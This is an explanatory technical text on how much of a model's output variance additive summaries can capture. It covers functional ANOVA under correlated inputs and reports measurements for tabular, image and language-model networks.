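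An estimated share can fall far outside its possible range when the output hardly varies, because every share has Var(f) in its denominator. Hoyt and Owen estimated a mean dimension of 4,108.99 for one output of their digit classifier, the probability that an image shows a 1, under uniformly random pixels. The mean dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs, which was 784. Random pixels almost never look like a 1, so this probability had a tiny variance. When nearly all the variance comes from rare cases, the estimate depends on how many of them fall in the samples for the numerator and the denominator. A bootstrap may not expose the problem, since it cannot resample cases that the original sample missed. An analyst should therefore report Var(f) and its error bar next to the share, and treat the share as unknown if that error bar is large relative to the variance.

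## What changes when inputs are correlated

The variance identity, the limit on additive summaries and the estimators described so far all assume independent inputs. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) calls independence extremely rare in observational data. In a lender's records, for example, people with high incomes may also have larger debts. When inputs are correlated, additive summaries still have a maximum fidelity, but the first-order Sobol' indices no longer add up to it.

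### Why the variances stop adding up

When inputs are correlated, the conditional average E[f | x1] can differ from the partial dependence of f on x1. The conditional average uses only the values of the other inputs that occur with a given value of x1, while partial dependence uses their values from all cases.

Owen and Prieur apply the recursive formula to a linear function of two correlated normal inputs. The simplest case is f = x1 + x2, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is r. If r is positive, x2 tends to be high when x1 is high, so the average output at a given x1 is (1 + r)x1. Each input's main effect therefore includes part of the other's effect. The two main effects add up to (1 + r)(x1 + x2), which differs from f by r(x1 + x2). The formula corrects for this with an interaction term of −r(x1 + x2), although f has no interaction.

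The variance of f is 2(1 + r) and each main effect has variance (1 + r)², so the two first-order indices add up to 1 + r. The sum is 1.5 at r = 0.5 and 0.5 at r = −0.5. The maximum fidelity is 1 in both cases because f is additive, so the sum of the indices can be higher or lower than this maximum.

### The limit becomes a best fit

Let g be the additive function with the smallest mean squared error under the joint distribution of the inputs. Its residual, f − g, must average zero at every value of every input, because otherwise adjusting that input's curve would reduce the error. The residual is therefore uncorrelated with every function of one input, and so with every additive function. The proof for independent inputs then applies with f − g in place of the sum of the interactions. The highest fidelity an additive summary can reach is the R² of g, which equals the main-effect share when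 the inputs are independent.

Consider f = x1x2 with the same correlated normal inputs. Its mean is r and its variance is 1 + r². At a given x1, the average of x2 is r × x1 and the average of x2² is r²x1² + 1 − r². The average output at a given x1 is therefore

E[f | x1] = r × x1² = r + r(x1² − 1)

This suggests a summary with one parabola per input:

g = r + a(x1² − 1) + a(x2² − 1)

The average of g at a given x1 is r + a(1 + r²)(x1² − 1). This equals the average of f at the same x1 if a = r/(1 + r²), and by symmetry the same value of a works for x2. The residual f − g then averages zero at every value of each input, so g is the best additive fit. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) gives the same two curves for this product.

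Each squared term has a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 2r². The variance of g is therefore a²(4 + 4r²), or 4r²/(1 + r²). Dividing by the variance of f gives

R² = 4r² / (1 + r²)²

| Correlation r | R² of the best additive fit | R² of the partial dependence summary | Sum of first-order indices | Squared H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0% | 0.80 | 1 |
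| 0.9 | 99% | 0% | 1.79 | 1 |

An identity shows why the fit becomes so good:

x1x2 = (x1² + x2²)/2 − (x1 − x2)²/2

The first part is additive. When the correlation is high, x1 and x2 are nearly equal in almost every case, so the second part is small.

Partial dependence does not capture this. Its curve for x1 is x1 times the average of x2 over all cases. That average is zero, so both curves are flat at every correlation. Their sum is a constant with a fidelity of zero, and H² is 1 because the interaction makes up the whole joint effect. This may be why distillation did so much better than partial dependence on Tan and colleagues' loan-scoring network.

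Correlation does not always raise the limit on how much an additive summary can capture. Suppose that x1 and x2 each equal +1 or −1 with equal chance and agree in 90% of cases. The product x1x2 then averages 0.8 at either value of x1 and at either value of x2, so the best additive fit is the constant 0.8, which explains none of the product's variance.

### Two measures for two questions

At r = 0.9, the best additive fit to x1x2 gives about 3.9 at both (2, 2), where the true value is 4, and (2, −2), where the true value is −4. The error at (2, −2) has almost no effect on R² because points like it are very rare. The inputs there differ by 4, which is about nine standard deviations from the mean difference.

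R² is computed only over cases in the reference distribution, while the H-statistic uses partial dependence curves, which involve all combinations of the inputs' values. An H² of 1 is correct for the product at any correlation, because raising x1 increases the output when x2 is positive and reduces it when x2 is negative. An R² of 99% is also correct, because x2 almost always has the same sign as x1 and nearly the same size.

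A high R² of this kind depends on the correlation. If the correlation fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the fidelity of the same summary would fall from 0.99 to about 0.47. With independent inputs it would be about −1.8, much worse than predicting the mean, even though the model had not changed. R² is therefore not enough for an auditor who expects the population to change or wants to know how the model treats unusual applicants.

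### The generalised decomposition

Charles Stone and later Giles Hooker extended functional ANOVA to dependent inputs. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007), Hooker chooses the components whose sum approximates f with the least squared error, weighted by the density of the inputs. The components must satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which means that each is uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs.

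For a pair of inputs, the rule requires f12 to average zero over the values of x2 that occur with each value of x1, and vice versa. Main effects only need a mean of zero, so the function x1 + x2 keeps its two main effects and has no interaction. For x1x2, the main effects are the two parabolas and the interaction is the residual, whose variance is (1 − r²)²/(1 + r²). This variance falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0.45 at r = 0.5 and 0.02 at r = 0.9.

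Under the rule, the main effects of different inputs can still be correlated, so the variance of f also includes their covariances. One way to divide the variance is to assign each component its covariance with f. These shares add up to the variance, but some can be negative. For f = x1 + 2x2 with a correlation of −0.8, the share is −33% for x1 and 133% for x2. Owen and Prieur object that an input the model ignores would have a share of zero and so rank above x1.

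Shapley effects have been recommended for correlated inputs. An input's Shapley effect is the increase in explained variance from adding it to the inputs already included, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The effects are never negative and add up to the variance of f. But an input can receive credit just for being correlated with another. If f = x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9, x2 receives about 40% of the variance although f does not use it. Shapley effects also don't show how much of the variance an additive summary can capture. For f = x1x2, they give each input half of the variance at every correlation.

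With three or more inputs, the main effects of the generalised decomposition may not give the best additive fit. The decomposition requires f12 to be uncorrelated with functions of x1 alone and of x2 alone, but not with functions of x3. Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and equal +1 or −1 with equal chance, that x3 equals their product in 90% of cases and its opposite otherwise, and that f = x1x2. The decomposition assigns all of f to the interaction between x1 and x2, so every main effect is zero. Yet the additive summary 0.8x3 has a fidelity of 0.64, because x3 is correlated with x1x2.

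This summary describes the outputs fairly well, but it relies on an input that the model never uses. Checking pairwise correlations would not reveal the dependence, because all three are zero and the dependence appears only when the three inputs are considered together. To find the limit, an analyst should therefore fit an additive model directly to the outputs instead of adding up the main effects of the generalised decomposition.

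### Why impossible combinations cause trouble

Stone and Hooker's result assumes that the inputs fill a box, such as all values between 0 and 1, and that their density stays above some positive number throughout it. Without such a condition, the components may not be unique. For example, if x2 always equals x1, the output x1² could be a main effect of x1, a main effect of x2 or any mixture of the two.

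*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) relaxes the condition. However the inputs are split into two groups, the joint density must be at least a fixed fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. Owen and Prieur note that this condition still fails for normal inputs with any nonzero correlation, and for regions where some combinations of input values are missing, such as the triangle where x1 is never larger than x2.

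*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two weaker conditions. Roughly, no group of inputs can determine inputs outside the group, and the dependence between groups must not be too close to perfect. Two normal inputs satisfy both conditions at any correlation other than 1 or −1, so the decomposition of x1x2 above is valid.

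Fidelity also doesn't measure how well a summary matches the model on input combinations that never occur. Owen and Prieur describe inputs that take only the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every function on these three points is additive. A model that computes the logical OR of the inputs equals x1 + x2 on all three, so that sum has a fidelity of 1, even though at (1, 1) the model would give 1 and the sum would give 2.

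### How to compute the components

An analyst has to solve for the components of the generalised decomposition together. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that they do not follow from one another by repeated averaging and subtraction. For x1x2, that recursive formula would make each parabola too large by a factor of 1 + r².

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for the decomposition when each input has a finite number of categories. The components are built from functions that equal +1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the combination of categories. Dividing by this probability makes the functions hierarchically orthogonal.

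In the earlier example of two inputs that agree in 90% of cases, the two combinations in which they agree each have probability 0.45, and the other two each have probability 0.05. Dividing x1x2 by these probabilities gives about 2.22 when the inputs agree and −20 when they disagree. The average at either value of x1 is 0.9 × 2.22 − 0.1 × 20, which is zero apart from rounding.

A system of linear equations then gives the weight of each function. Standard computers can solve the full system for up to about 10,000 combinations of input values. For sparse data, the analyst needs only as many functions as there are distinct combinations in the sample. If some combinations are impossible, the formulas still work but the answer is not unique. It depends on which functions the analyst keeps, and Ferrere and colleagues favour those of low order.

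For continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs with products of polynomials and the probabilities with densities in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. They prove that every function with finite variance has a unique and stable expansion in this basis. The result requires the inputs to fill a box and their density to stay between two positive, finite bounds. Dividing by a density close to zero produces very large values.

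To use the basis, an analyst estimates the densities, chooses a maximum order and polynomial degree, and fits the weights to the model's outputs by least squares. For a model with 20 inputs, fitting main effects and pairs with polynomials up to degree 5 takes 4,851 weights. The method requires only queries to the model. In tests, first- and second-order components reproduced most of the output variance. Ferrere and colleagues have not yet analysed how errors in the estimated densities affect the components.

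Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm decomposes a tree ensemble using the fact that each tree's output is constant within each of its regions. For each tree, it builds a grid from the values at which the tree splits each input. It then finds components that are constant within each grid cell by minimising the squared error in reproducing the tree plus a penalty for breaking the orthogonality rule. Adding the components from all the trees gives the components of the ensemble.

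The main theory again assumes a density with a positive lower limit, although Bénard extends the decomposition to densities with zeros by averaging over cells. Cells without data take the value of a neighbouring cell, so the components there are guesses. TreeHFD also requires access to the trees' internal structure, which someone investigating a black box does not have, and the computation it needs rises steeply with tree depth.

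Bénard tested the algorithm on boosted trees trained on the function sin(2πx1) + x1x2 + x3x4, with six normal inputs that had pairwise correlations of 0.5. The mean squared error for the main effect of x2 was 0.01 with TreeHFD and 0.23 with TreeSHAP, a standard way to compute SHAP values for trees. The true effect has a variance of only 0.32. On nine real datasets, the main effects and pairwise interactions left at most 3% of the boosted trees' output variance unexplained. For California house prices, the interaction between longitude and latitude accounted for 4% of the variance under TreeHFD and 16% under TreeSHAP, which mixed some of the main effects into the interaction.

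*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) isolates one input's contribution to a neural network's output, using the fact that the last layer of most networks is linear. It sets all the other inputs to zero, their average after standardisation, and records the activations just before the last layer. It then repeats this with only the chosen input set to zero. Each set of activations spans a space of possible output patterns across the cases. An oblique projection extracts the part of the network's output that belongs to the chosen input's space and removes anything that lies in the space of the other inputs.

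The result is unique if the two spaces have only the zero vector in common. If they share other vectors, a penalty on large coefficients selects one of the possible answers. In a test on a sum of four curves, the method recovered the curves with an average R² of 0.989, compared with 0.966 for an approximation of SHAP. The true function had no interactions, so the test could not show whether the method separates interactions from main effects.

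Caicedo and colleagues present the method as a generalisation of functional ANOVA, but its spaces come from the network's activations and do not include every function of an input, so it need not produce Stone and Hooker's components. Setting the other inputs to zero can also create unrealistic cases. For example, if two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9, then at the point (2, 0) the second input is more than four standard deviations from its expected value given the first.

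### Averaging over impossible cases or staying on the data

Partial dependence has the same problem. At a correlation of 0.9, cases with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, but the partial dependence curve at x1 = 2 also includes the model's output at x2 = −2. The training data may contain nothing similar, so that output may be arbitrary. Molnar and colleagues warn that global explanations give such outputs as much weight as those for realistic cases. Hooker makes the same objection to common diagnostics.

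Partial dependence isolates the model's own response by changing one input while leaving the distribution of the others alone. If the model ignores an input, its curve is flat. Conditional methods avoid unrealistic cases by averaging only over values that occur together, but they can show an effect for an unused input. If f = x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9, the average output at a given x2 is 0.9x2. That line helps predict the output from x2, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses x2. Molnar and colleagues describe methods such as partial dependence as true to the model and conditional methods as true to the data.

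Accumulated local effects are a compromise that moves each case only a short distance along one input, which keeps it close to the data, and gives a flat curve to an input the model doesn't use. For x1x2, the average slope at a given x1 is r × x1, and adding up these slopes gives the curve r(x1² − 1)/2. The sum of the two curves and the mean output has a fidelity of 0.55 at r = 0.5 and 0.98 at r = 0.9, not far below the maximums of 0.64 and 0.99.

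Accumulated curves are easy to misread, however. With x2 fixed, the product x1·x2 is a straight line in x1, but its accumulated curve is a parabola because the typical value of x2 changes with x1. Molnar and colleagues mention critics who find the curves unintuitive even for simple linear models with interactions.

Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, list six requirements for separating main effects from interactions. For example, decomposing a component again should leave it unchanged. They prove that accumulated local effects meet all six and that partial dependence does not. For the function x1x2, subtracting its mean r from the flat partial dependence curves leaves each input with a constant "main effect" of −r. Under the conditions that make the generalised decomposition unique, it must split x1 + x2 into its two terms, because they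 already satisfy its rule once their means are removed. Iwasawa and Matsumori argue, however, that it may fail to do so.

None of these methods accounts for why the inputs are correlated. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give the example of a video and an unauthorised copy. The two are identical, so data alone cannot show which deserves the credit, but anyone who knows the history would give it all to the original. Gao and Zhao use a causal graph to represent this knowledge and measure how much the outcome varies when they redraw the part of an input that its causes do not determine. Their method requires a correct graph and further assumptions that cannot be fully checked with data.

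Fidelity is defined by the reference distribution, so it makes sense to judge a summary's fidelity on inputs that follow the data. Fitting an additive model to the outputs, as described earlier, still works if the queries are real cases. The estimators that swap inputs between points are unsuitable because they create new combinations of inputs. Partial dependence and the H-statistic can still help show how the model behaves when inputs vary separately, if its outputs for such cases matter.

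### Spurious interactions

Correlated inputs can also lead a model to learn interactions that the process behind the data does not contain. Friedman and Popescu explain that if the outcome depends nonlinearly on one input, a model can often fit the data equally well with an interaction between that input and a highly correlated one. Suppose the outcome is x1² and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.99. The correlation between x1x2 and x1² is then 0.995, so a model that learned the product would be almost as accurate as one that learned the square. Its H² for the pair would be 1, even though the outcome depends only on x1.

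To discourage such interactions, Friedman and Popescu change how their trees choose splits. When the algorithm evaluates a split on an input already used higher up the same branch, it multiplies the expected improvement by a factor greater than 1. This makes another input correlated with that one less likely to join it in the same rule, though it can still enter the model through other rules. They recommend the largest factor that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data. The method works only for tree-based models and only during training, and it is less effective against forms of dependence other than high correlation. Their bootstrap provides a further check because its artificial datasets keep the original inputs, and so the dependence between them.

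A faithful summary must still include such an interaction, because a model that has learned x1x2 in place of x1² returns −4 at (2, −2), where the true relationship gives 4.

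## What has been measured in neural networks

A trained network's main-effect share can only be found by measuring it. Researchers have measured it, or quantities that limit it, in networks that take tables, images or text. The results range from at least 94% of the variance for a network that predicts incomes from census records to about 30% for a language model that answers questions about a paragraph. The studies define inputs, outputs and reference distributions differently, so these figures can't be used to rank the networks.

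### Networks trained on tables

In some of the main early work, Tan and colleagues (2018) trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on five tabular datasets and distilled each network into an additive model. The distilled output was the log-odds for classifiers and the predicted value for the bike-rental and loan networks. The cases came from the datasets, so the reference distribution kept the correlations between inputs.

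They first tested the method on two formulas with ten independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. The first formula was additive, and the distilled model had a root mean squared error of 0.07 against the network. The second added three terms that combine inputs, such as x1x2, and the error rose to 0.35. These interactions have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so no additive function could fit the formula more closely, and distillation seems to have found the best additive summary. The interactions account for about 2% of the formula's variance, so the summary's fidelity was about 98%.

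The table shows the results on real data for additive models with spline curves. The last two columns compare predictions with actual outcomes, using a typical error for the first two datasets and AUC for the others. AUC is the percentage of the time that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

| Dataset | Additive model's error against the network | Network against outcomes | Additive model against outcomes |
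|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | error 0.38 | error 0.98 |
| Loan scores | 1.71 | error 1.91 | error 2.34 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 1.75 | AUC 94.1 | AUC 90.6 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | AUC 82.2 | AUC 82.1 |
| FICO credit | 0.14 | AUC 79.4 | AUC 79.5 |

Tan and colleagues do not report the variance of each network's output, so readers cannot convert the errors in the first column into R². An error of 0.35 in the log-odds could be a large or small part of the variation.

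The accuracy figures show whether the missing part was useful for prediction. If the additive model's departures from the bike network were unrelated to the network's own errors, its error against actual rentals would be about 1.00, the square root of 0.38² + 0.92². Its actual error is 0.98, so nearly everything it missed was a genuine pattern in bike demand. For the loan network, the same calculation gives 2.56 but the actual error is 2.34, so some of what the additive model left out was probably the network's overfitting. On the pneumonia and FICO data, the additive models predicted outcomes about as well as the networks, so the interactions in those networks hardly helped accuracy, though a faithful summary of the networks would still have to include them.

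Adding pairwise interactions to the bike model lowered its error from 0.98 to 0.60. The 0.98 matches the model's error against actual rentals, not against the network. If the model's departures from the network are again unrelated to the network's own errors, adding pairs reduces its distance from the network from 0.92 to about 0.46, which removes roughly three quarters of the variance that single curves missed.

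Averaging the bike network's SHAP values also removed the interactions they captured. The individual SHAP contributions, added up for each case, predicted rentals with an error of 0.37, practically the same as the network's. When Tan and colleagues averaged the contributions into one curve per input, the error rose to 1.02.

They also distilled much smaller networks with a single layer of eight units. The additive models matched these networks more closely than they matched the larger ones on four of the five datasets, all but FICO. The closer match may reflect outputs that varied less rather than higher main-effect shares. In a network that Tan and colleagues followed through training, the log-odds grew more extreme as it overfitted, and larger outputs increase the distance from a summary even if the main-effect share stays the same.

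### Newer results on tables

In 2026, Ferrere and colleagues published R² values for networks with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. They used the polynomial basis for correlated inputs described earlier, again with the datasets as the reference distribution.

| Dataset | Inputs | Cases | Effects in the summary | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 14 | 48,842 | main effects | 0.94 |
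| Superconductivity | 81 | 21,263 | main effects | 0.89 |
| California housing | 8 | 20,640 | main effects | 0.88 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 768 | main effects and pairs | 0.99 |
| Electrical grid | 12 | 10,000 | main effects and pairs | 0.95 |
| Bike sharing | 8 | 17,379 | main effects and pairs | 0.91 |

With main effects only, the method fits an additive model directly to the network's outputs, so its R² is a lower bound on the R² of the best additive fit, apart from sampling error. For cases like those in the data, one curve per input can explain at least 94% of the variance in the census network's outputs and 88% in the California network's. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for a different California network reached an R² of only about 0.65 on the income range used for training. Much of what a linear summary misses may therefore be curvature.

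Ferrere and colleagues fitted and scored each summary on the whole dataset, which makes a summary with many coefficients look better than it is. The effect must be tiny for the census and California figures, because the census fit has at most 141 coefficients for 48,842 cases and the California fit at most 81 for 20,640. The Pima result is less secure, because the fit with pairs starts from 741 candidate coefficients for only 768 cases. Scoring it on fresh cases would be a better test, but the method does not simply memorise the outputs. An automatic selection step discards many of the candidates, and with the same number to start from, the method reached an R² of only 0.85 for a boosted-tree model of the same data.

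The fits may also understate how additive the networks are. Ferrere and colleagues applied the same method to neural additive models, which sum the outputs of a separate small network for each input. These models have no interactions, so a perfect additive summary exists. The method recovered essentially all of their variance on the electrical-grid and Pima data, but only 94% on the California data. The missing 6% must come from polynomials that don't fit the curves exactly. Some of the 12% missing from the summary of the ordinary California network may have the same cause.

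For the last three datasets in the table, Ferrere and colleagues report only summaries that include pairs, so the results do not show that main effects alone would have been inadequate. Pairs may hardly matter in the Pima network. Ferrere and colleagues also measure the overlap between each pair's component and the corresponding main effects, but only for pairs that account for at least 1% of the variance. The overlap is above zero for the bike and grid networks but 0.00 for the Pima network, probably because no pair in the Pima network reached 1%.

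The evidence that pairs of features matter is better for bike rentals. In the network from 2026, day of the week accounts for about 2% of total importance when the score uses main effects and 10% when it uses SHAP values. We would expect this difference if the day matters mainly by changing the effect of the hour, as Tan and colleagues found in their own bike network.

Ferrere and colleagues specify log-odds for the effects of the additive models but give no scale for the ordinary networks, so the output scale of the census result is uncertain. If the 94% refers to log-odds, the figure for probabilities may not be similar.

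### A digit classifier with 784 pixels

The main measurements on image networks are earlier and give the mean dimension instead of the main-effect share. In 2020, Hoyt and Owen studied a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The network identified handwritten digits in new 784-pixel images with 98.5% accuracy.

The mean dimension requires independent inputs, but the pixels in a real digit are strongly dependent because they form strokes. Hoyt and Owen therefore drew each pixel independently, using 13 different reference distributions in turn. In one, every pixel was black or white at random, and in another it was a random shade of grey. A third drew each pixel from its values across all the real images, and the other ten did the same using only images of one digit. A draw based on images of sevens looks like noise in the shape of a seven, with brighter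 pixels where sevens usually have ink.

Hoyt and Owen measured the network's ten outputs before and after the softmax, which gives 130 combinations of output and distribution at each stage. Before the softmax, every mean dimension was between 1.35 and 1.92. The main-effect share is at least 2 minus the mean dimension, so it was at least 65% at the lowest mean dimension and at least 8% at the highest. When they drew the pixels from all the real images together, the mean dimensions were 1.70 to 1.90, which correspond to minimum shares of 30% to 10%.

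A function with a mean dimension of 1.92 can be far from additive, because interactions between pairs of pixels could account for up to 92% of its variance. Interactions of three or more pixels account for at most 46%, and those of 100 or more for less than 1%. A summary with single-pixel effects and pairs could therefore capture at least 54% of the variance, although it would have to cover 306,936 pairs.

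The main-effect share could be well above the guaranteed minimum. Hoyt and Owen also estimated each pixel's first-order index for the distribution based on zeros. The sum of these indices would be the main-effect share, but they present the indices only as images and don't report the sum.

After the softmax, most mean dimensions were between about 3 and 20. The largest plausible value was 36, for the probability of a 0 when the pixels came from images of ones. All the values are above 2, so none guarantees that an additive summary captures any of the variance in the probabilities. The two impossible estimates, 936 for black-and-white pixels and more than 4,000 for random greys, were both for the probability of a 1, which hardly varied.

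Hoyt and Owen attribute the increase to the exponentials in the softmax. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a score with a largely additive structure becomes a probability with a largely multiplicative one. For images based on zeros, their maps of the indices show that the probability of a 0 depends on strong interactions in a spot just left of the centre. This spot seems to help distinguish zeros from twos and eights, and it is fainter in the map for the score before the softmax.

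The values stay between 1.35 and 1.92 across 13 very different distributions, but all 13 have independent pixels. They therefore describe how the network responds to noise, and an additive summary could do better or worse on real digits.

### Where interactions arise inside a network

In 2022, Hahn and colleagues measured the mean dimension at each layer, treating every neuron as an output. They first trained a small network on the three-input Ishigami function. The network's mean dimension was 1.241, almost identical to the function's 1.24, so main effects account for at least about 76% of the network's variance.

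Each neuron in the first layer starts by calculating a weighted sum of the inputs, which is additive, and the average mean dimension at this stage was 1.008. The average rose to 1.19 after the ReLU activation, a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. Activations also raised the average in the second layer, while the weighted sums did not. This is expected, since a network without activations would be linear.

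The activation function can affect a network's mean dimension even before training. Hahn and colleagues gave a network random weights and 200 independent, normally distributed inputs. With ReLU, the mean dimension was 1.86, which guarantees only that the main-effect share is at least 14%. With the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve, the mean dimension was 1.05, so the share was at least 95%. A high share can therefore come from the architecture and the input distribution rather than from anything the network has learned.

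Another network, with 12 independent inputs, approximated a simulator of radiation doses from buried nuclear waste with an R² of 0.974. Its mean dimension rose early in training and then levelled off at about 2.1, so the inequality does not guarantee that an additive summary captures any of the network's variance.

For real images, Hahn and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They replaced the pixels with principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the pixels. The output was the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, so it measured how badly the network did on each image.

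| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |

LeNet-5 is a small early design, while the other two have more than a hundred layers each. Within the ResNet family, deeper networks tended to rely on interactions among more inputs. The mean dimension rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, then stayed close to 8 with 101 and 152. The effect of the activation function was less consistent than in the random network. LeNet-5 ended at a mean dimension of 3.18 with the hyperbolic tangent and 2.69 with ReLU, although ReLU added more at each activation step.

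These figures are useful for comparing networks but are not exact mean dimensions. Principal components are uncorrelated but can still depend on one another, so changing one at a time, as the method does, can produce combinations that no photograph contains. Some of the averages for layers of LeNet-5 were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.79, although a true mean dimension cannot be below 1. Dependence between the components is a likely cause. Even if the figures were exact, they would not guarantee any main-effect share for the three architectures, but a high mean dimension does not rule out a good additive summary.

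### Language models and masked words

The inputs of a language model are harder to define, because the third word of one review does not correspond to the third word of another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore explains one prompt at a time. It divides the prompt into words or sentences and treats each as an input with two values, present or masked. Masking replaces a word with a marker for an unknown word. The fidelity tests use masks chosen uniformly at random, so each input is present half the time, independently of the others.

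This is the balanced two-valued case of the Fourier expansion, so the R² of the best linear fit equals the main-effect share for that prompt.

Kang and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 film reviews, and the output was its score for "positive" before conversion to a probability. The other two tasks each used 100 examples with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the inputs were sentences. DROP questions require operations such as counting or addition on facts from a paragraph, and the inputs were words. For both, the output was the logarithm of the probability of the model's original answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

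The table shows the average R² for some of the prompt lengths, measured on 10,000 new masks per prompt. SPEX, the method in the last column, searches for the largest Fourier coefficients up to about order five without testing every group of inputs.

| Task | Number of inputs | Linear fit | Fit with pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
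| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too many pairs | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | too many pairs | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | too many pairs | 0.63 |

The linear fits used between 16,000 and 43,000 masks per prompt, far more than the number of coefficients. Their R² should therefore be within one or two percentage points of the main-effect share, even for the longest reviews. One weight per word captures most of the variance for the film reviews but less than a third for short DROP paragraphs. SPEX's figures are lower bounds on what a summary with interactions could achieve, because SPEX may miss many small coefficients.

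A double negative shows how an interaction can arise. In "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "never" or "fails" alone reverses the meaning, while deleting both restores it. If a score is +1 when both words are present or both are masked, and −1 otherwise, it is a product of two balanced inputs and its main-effect share is zero.

For a question that combines several facts, suppose the model answers correctly only if k particular sentences are all present, and let the output be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The main-effect share is then k/(2^k − 1), or 67% for two sentences, 43% for three and 27% for four. The HotpotQA questions need at most three sentences, and the linear fits' R² values of 0.38 to 0.53 are close to the share for three. But adding pairwise interactions would raise the R² to 0.86 in the idealised three-sentence case, and it raised it only to 0.63 in the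 shortest HotpotQA prompts, so the real model's response to missing sentences is evidently more complicated.

SHAP values did much worse than the linear fits. Treated as a linear summary, they had an average R² of 0.62 on the shortest reviews and −17.3 on the longest. SHAP values must add up to the output for the complete prompt, and the version Kang and colleagues used gives most weight to masks that remove almost everything or almost nothing. As a result, they predict the output poorly when half the words are missing.

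### What a share for one prompt means

A main-effect share of 84% for a ten-word review describes how masking random words in that review changes the score. The reference distribution consists of masked versions of that one review, most of them missing about half their words. The figures in the table average such results over many texts, but the average is still not the model's main-effect share over all prompts.

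Even if the share were 100% for every prompt, a single list of word weights might not summarise the model. "Never" could raise the score in one review and lower it in another, even if each review were perfectly additive under masking. A list with one weight for "never" would then be wrong about at least one of the reviews. A share over all prompts would require inputs that mean the same thing in every prompt, as income does for every loan applicant.

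Kang and colleagues also examined a single prompt for GPT-4o mini, a model whose internals are not public. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is already heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. In the SHAP chart, the two occurrences of "trolley" had the largest negative effects. Using SPEX, they found a negative interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"), which a chart of separate word effects could not show. They suggest that this combination triggered the model's memory of the standard puzzle.

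### The plateau of linear fits

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a prompt with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs and reading the Fourier coefficients from the trees. They tested the method on longer film reviews, on HotpotQA and DROP with Llama models of eight billion parameters, and on images with captions. For the captioned images, they used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and treated image patches and caption words as the inputs.

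As Butler and colleagues increased the number of masks, the R² of the linear fit levelled off while that of ProxySPEX kept rising. On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the linear fit. The plateau cannot come from fitting straight lines to curved effects, because each input has only two values. Butler and colleagues penalized large coefficients in the linear fit, but they chose the size of the penalty by testing on held-out data. The plateau is therefore good evidence that these fits were close to the best that a linear model could do on these prompts.

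The trees work well because when an interaction in these models is large, the coefficients of its subsets tend to be large too. For example, if the interaction of "never", "fails" and "impress" is large, at least some of its three pairs usually have large coefficients. To measure this, Butler and colleagues took the k largest coefficients for a prompt. For each one, they removed each input in turn and calculated the fraction of the resulting subsets that were also among the k largest, then averaged these fractions. The average was above 80% for various values of k, in 20 film reviews and 20 images with captions.

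This average makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because main effects usually count as complete matches. Removing a main effect's only input leaves the constant, which normally has a large coefficient. If half of the largest coefficients were main effects, an average of 80% would mean that only 60% of the relevant subsets were present for the interactions. Butler and colleagues also ran SPEX on each example until its R² exceeded 0.9, so the evidence comes from models that a limited number of terms could describe well.

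If the pattern is general, functions like x1x2x3, which have a strong interaction but no lower-order effects, are rare in these models. A chart of main effects would then usually include the inputs involved in the important interactions, but it would not show how those inputs combine. Its R² could also be low, because a coefficient can be among the largest few hundred and still contribute little variance.

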